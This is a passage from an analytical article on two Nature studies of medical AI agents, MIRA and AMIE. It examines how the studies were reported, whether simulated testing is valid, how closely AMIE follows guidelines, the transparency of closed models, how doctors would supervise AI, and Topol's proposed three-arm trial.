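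Two other Chinese reports follow the press release closely. Feng's *堪比内科医生，科学家开发医疗AI模型管理患者* (2026), published on 18 June, includes the warning that AMIE needs more work before clinical use, but Zhang's *两个AI模型实现诊断到治疗全面管理* (2026), published four days later, omits it. Zhang also reports as a result that MIRA's responses matched the patients' recorded histories. In the study, the simulated patient's responses matched them, because Kather's team had designed it that way.

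The Financial Times wrongly reported that the studies suggest specialist medical tools give better advice than general consumer models. AMIE's medication test suggests the opposite, as Xing says near the end of the same article.

### Does success in a simulation predict good care?

Catherine Pope, a medical sociologist at Oxford, told the Science Media Centre that both studies were some distance from "the messy, complex, human world of everyday healthcare". She also thinks LLMs cannot replace the human side of care.

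Unni objects that machine learning systems often do worse on cases that differ from their training data, and that it isn't obvious how an LLM will behave in an unfamiliar situation. He therefore wants large-scale real-world testing before anyone claims that these systems are useful. He also lists the LLM-based patient as a main limitation of "the papers", but this applies only to MIRA, since human actors played AMIE's patients.

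Dominic Oliver, a psychiatry researcher at Oxford who has done paid consultancy for Google DeepMind, points out that the simulated patients and actors used to test the two systems already had the facts of the illness in front of them. Real patients may not know which symptoms matter, or may not realise that something is a symptom. For example, an actor whose script lists breathlessness will answer "yes" when a doctor asks about breathing problems, but someone who has slowly become breathless may answer "no" because they think they are just unfit.

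There is some evidence that AI does worse when it has to deal with real people. In *AI medical chatbots*, published in the BMJ a month before the *Nature* papers, Salisbury (2026) compared the problem to drugs that work in a test tube but not in the body. She wrote that ChatGPT had scored more than 95% on the American medical licensing exam, but that chatbots reached the right diagnosis in only 35% of cases when they had to interact with real people. She was probably referring to the randomised trial reported in Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* (2026), in which people who asked AI about symptoms made no better decisions than people who used other methods, such as an internet search.

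That result may not carry over to MIRA and AMIE. People who consult a general chatbot mostly decide what to tell it, whereas MIRA and AMIE take a history and ask follow-up questions. Google's Boston clinic study is more relevant. In it, AMIE's plans were less practical and less cost-effective than the clinicians'. Xing criticised the *Nature* paper for returning to a simulation without addressing these weaknesses. But Google ran the simulation, which used actors as patients, in November 2024, before the first Boston patient chatted with AMIE. The clinic results are still the better guide to how AMIE's plans would fare in practice.

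The best defence of the simulations is that AI systems need some testing before a trial with patients. Unni himself calls this work "the necessary step" before real-world testing. In the peer-review file of *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, the referee who raised the "perfect historian" objection accepted that a test with real patients would probably be a new study. A simulation also lets an AI system and several doctors treat the same patient, which no hospital could arrange. Jorge Reis-Filho, who heads AI for science innovation at AstraZeneca, considers this MIRA's main contribution. In the post reproduced by OncoDaily, he wrote that researchers can now benchmark the whole series of decisions instead of only the final diagnosis.

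This is a good reason to run simulations. A bad result justifies stopping, but a good result is weaker evidence because the simulation may have left out problems that would occur in practice.

### Is following guidelines a merit?

AMIE followed guidelines more closely than the PCPs did, and Topol doubts that this is "necessarily a good thing". He argues that guidelines suit most patients but don't account for an individual's fears, past experiences or finances. Many also rest more on expert opinion than on evidence. He worries that following them too closely could weaken the bond between doctor and patient. Valencia raised a milder version of this concern in a remark about AMIE's orthodoxy.

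Topol somewhat overstates how closely AMIE kept to the guidelines. He gives its alignment as 100% and that of the primary care physicians as 86%, but those figures show how often the treatments at the third visit cited a guideline. The figures for following the guidelines were 97% and 79%. AMIE's plans also conflicted with guidelines without good reason about as often as the doctors' plans did.

He also treats precision and adherence to guidelines as parts of the same problem. In his example, AMIE specified amoxicillin, its dose and duration, and a check for penicillin allergy. But naming a drug and a dose doesn't require a doctor to follow the guideline, and checking for an allergy helps fit the treatment to the patient.

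The strongest argument for guidelines is that doctors often depart from them by accident. Some of the PCPs' plans, for example, may have left out a useful drug through oversight rather than clinical judgment. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast imaging specialist in Barcelona, told the Science Media Centre that AI could make care more consistent and evidence-based, as long as humans supervise it.

Topol's criticism is strongest for patients whom guidelines serve badly. A doctor who followed the guideline for each illness might prescribe a dozen drugs to a frail 85-year-old with five chronic illnesses. Specialists could test AMIE on this by writing scenarios in which they agree beforehand that a good doctor would depart from the guideline, then checking whether AMIE does.

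MIRA's study has a related weakness, Jacko points out, because several of its measures reward agreement with what the Boston doctors did, which may not have been the best care. The exception was drugs for the acute illness. These were scored against guidelines, which gave MIRA and the doctors it was compared with more freedom than scoring against the hospital record would have.

### Can outsiders trust a closed system?

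Valencia's sharpest criticism is that AMIE cannot be independently evaluated because its code, unlike MIRA's, is not open. His comment appears in two English versions. In the Science Media Centre's version, he says AMIE is "not something we can ultimately rely on". In the more defensible version, in Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026), he says only that the lack of access limits how much people can trust the reported results.

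Google gave *Nature*'s referees some access to AMIE, according to the peer-review file of *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*. The editor passed on the logins so that the referees could stay anonymous. They could start a conversation with AMIE at the first, second or third visit and see the actor's instructions beside it. Google also supplied its prompts and two complete scenarios, including the actors' conversations with both AMIE and a primary care physician.

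One referee had said in the first round of review that sharing the model would be best and that releasing the conversations and their ratings would be second best. After trying AMIE and reading the two scenarios, the referee still wrote, "I would not use or suggest implementation of such a tool without more transparency." Google then agreed to release all 120 scenarios with AMIE's responses, and the referee called this "an excellent contribution".

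Outsiders can use the release to check what AMIE told the actors, but they can't test how it would respond to anyone else. For example, they can't find out whether it would notice a drug interaction that wasn't in the scenarios. Most of the doctors' side of the comparison also remains closed to them.

Google found that newer models did well without AMIE's training, so other researchers could test the approach by using one of them with the published prompts and scenarios. This would show whether the method works, but it wouldn't verify the scores of the AMIE version that was compared with primary care physicians.

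MIRA isn't fully open either, because its public code depends on GPT-4o, a closed model. Kather says in his LinkedIn post that hospitals must make sure they still have access to the underlying LLMs. If OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o, nobody will be able to repeat the experiment exactly.

Independent researchers can still test a closed model fairly, as Agweyu and colleagues did in their trial of AI Consult in Kenya. Outside researchers most need permission to run the system on their own patients or cases and publish what they find. Google could allow this for AMIE without releasing its weights.

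### Autopilots and responsibility

Kather compares AI agents to an aircraft's autopilot. He told TU Dresden that they can take over routine tasks, but "ultimate responsibility will always remain with the physicians". Pope and Miranda Gómez also expect doctors and AI to work together.

The surgeon who reviewed the MIRA paper was more specific about which tasks to hand over. In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, the surgeon picked out ordering drugs, ordering laboratory tests, and helping a doctor think through a diagnosis as useful. The surgeon thought AI could do very well at the tedious task of going through a patient's home medicines. The surgeon didn't want MIRA to choose an operation, but would "love" help with the paperwork to request one.

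The surgeon also questioned why the team had built a simulated conversation and an examination step, since doctors will keep doing those jobs for the foreseeable future. The surgeon thought a hospital wouldn't buy MIRA to replace the whole process but might use parts of the system.

Miranda Gómez values MIRA for a similar reason. He thinks its most important advance is turning clinical reasoning into orders a hospital system can use, rather than its slightly better diagnoses. In his opinion, this makes MIRA the closest thing so far to a "clinical co-pilot".

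Kather's team tested MIRA and Google's team tested AMIE without a doctor in charge of either system, so neither *Nature* study shows how well a doctor would supervise the AI. Supervision could be difficult even if the AI is usually right. The review of MIRA's prescriptions described three problems among 468 drug orders. At that rate, a doctor would approve about 155 sound orders for every one that needed changing, and might well stop reading them carefully.

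Doctors can also ignore good advice, as many clinical officers did with AI Consult's warnings. Kather's suggestion that doctors approve each order with a click would make clear who is responsible, but it wouldn't ensure that they catch errors. A better design might let doctors approve routine blood tests as a group and ask them for a reason before they approve a high-risk drug.

### Topol's three-arm trial

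To settle how doctors and AI should share the work, Topol proposes randomised trials that compare patients' outcomes under three arrangements:

- AI handles the case from start to finish
- clinicians work without AI
- clinicians and AI work together

The third group in Topol's design, doctors using AI, is essential because a good score for AI alone doesn't show that a doctor using it will do equally well. The design would show whether supervision makes patients safer and whether AI helps the doctors who use it.

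Topol doesn't expect such a trial soon. It would be hard to fund and carry out, and the models are improving so quickly that the results could be out of date by the time they appeared. A trial with three groups would also need about 6,000 people to detect a one-quarter reduction in an outcome that affects 10% of patients, or about 8,000 after correcting for three comparisons. For an outcome that affects 2% of patients, the total would be around 43,000.

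The biggest obstacle to the trial Topol describes is the group treated by AI alone. If a physician must always remain responsible, as Kather believes, no hospital could run that part of the trial as described. A doctor would at least have to watch and step in when necessary, as the internists did in Boston, so the group would no longer be treated by AI alone.

The other two groups are easier to set up. The Kenyan trial used this design, and its results appeared about 14 months after it began. Kather writes in the OncoDaily post that his group plans to bring its agents into routine care and run clinical trials once hospitals have fixed their infrastructure. A practical first trial would compare doctors who use MIRA with doctors who don't, which would test the role he wants MIRA to have.
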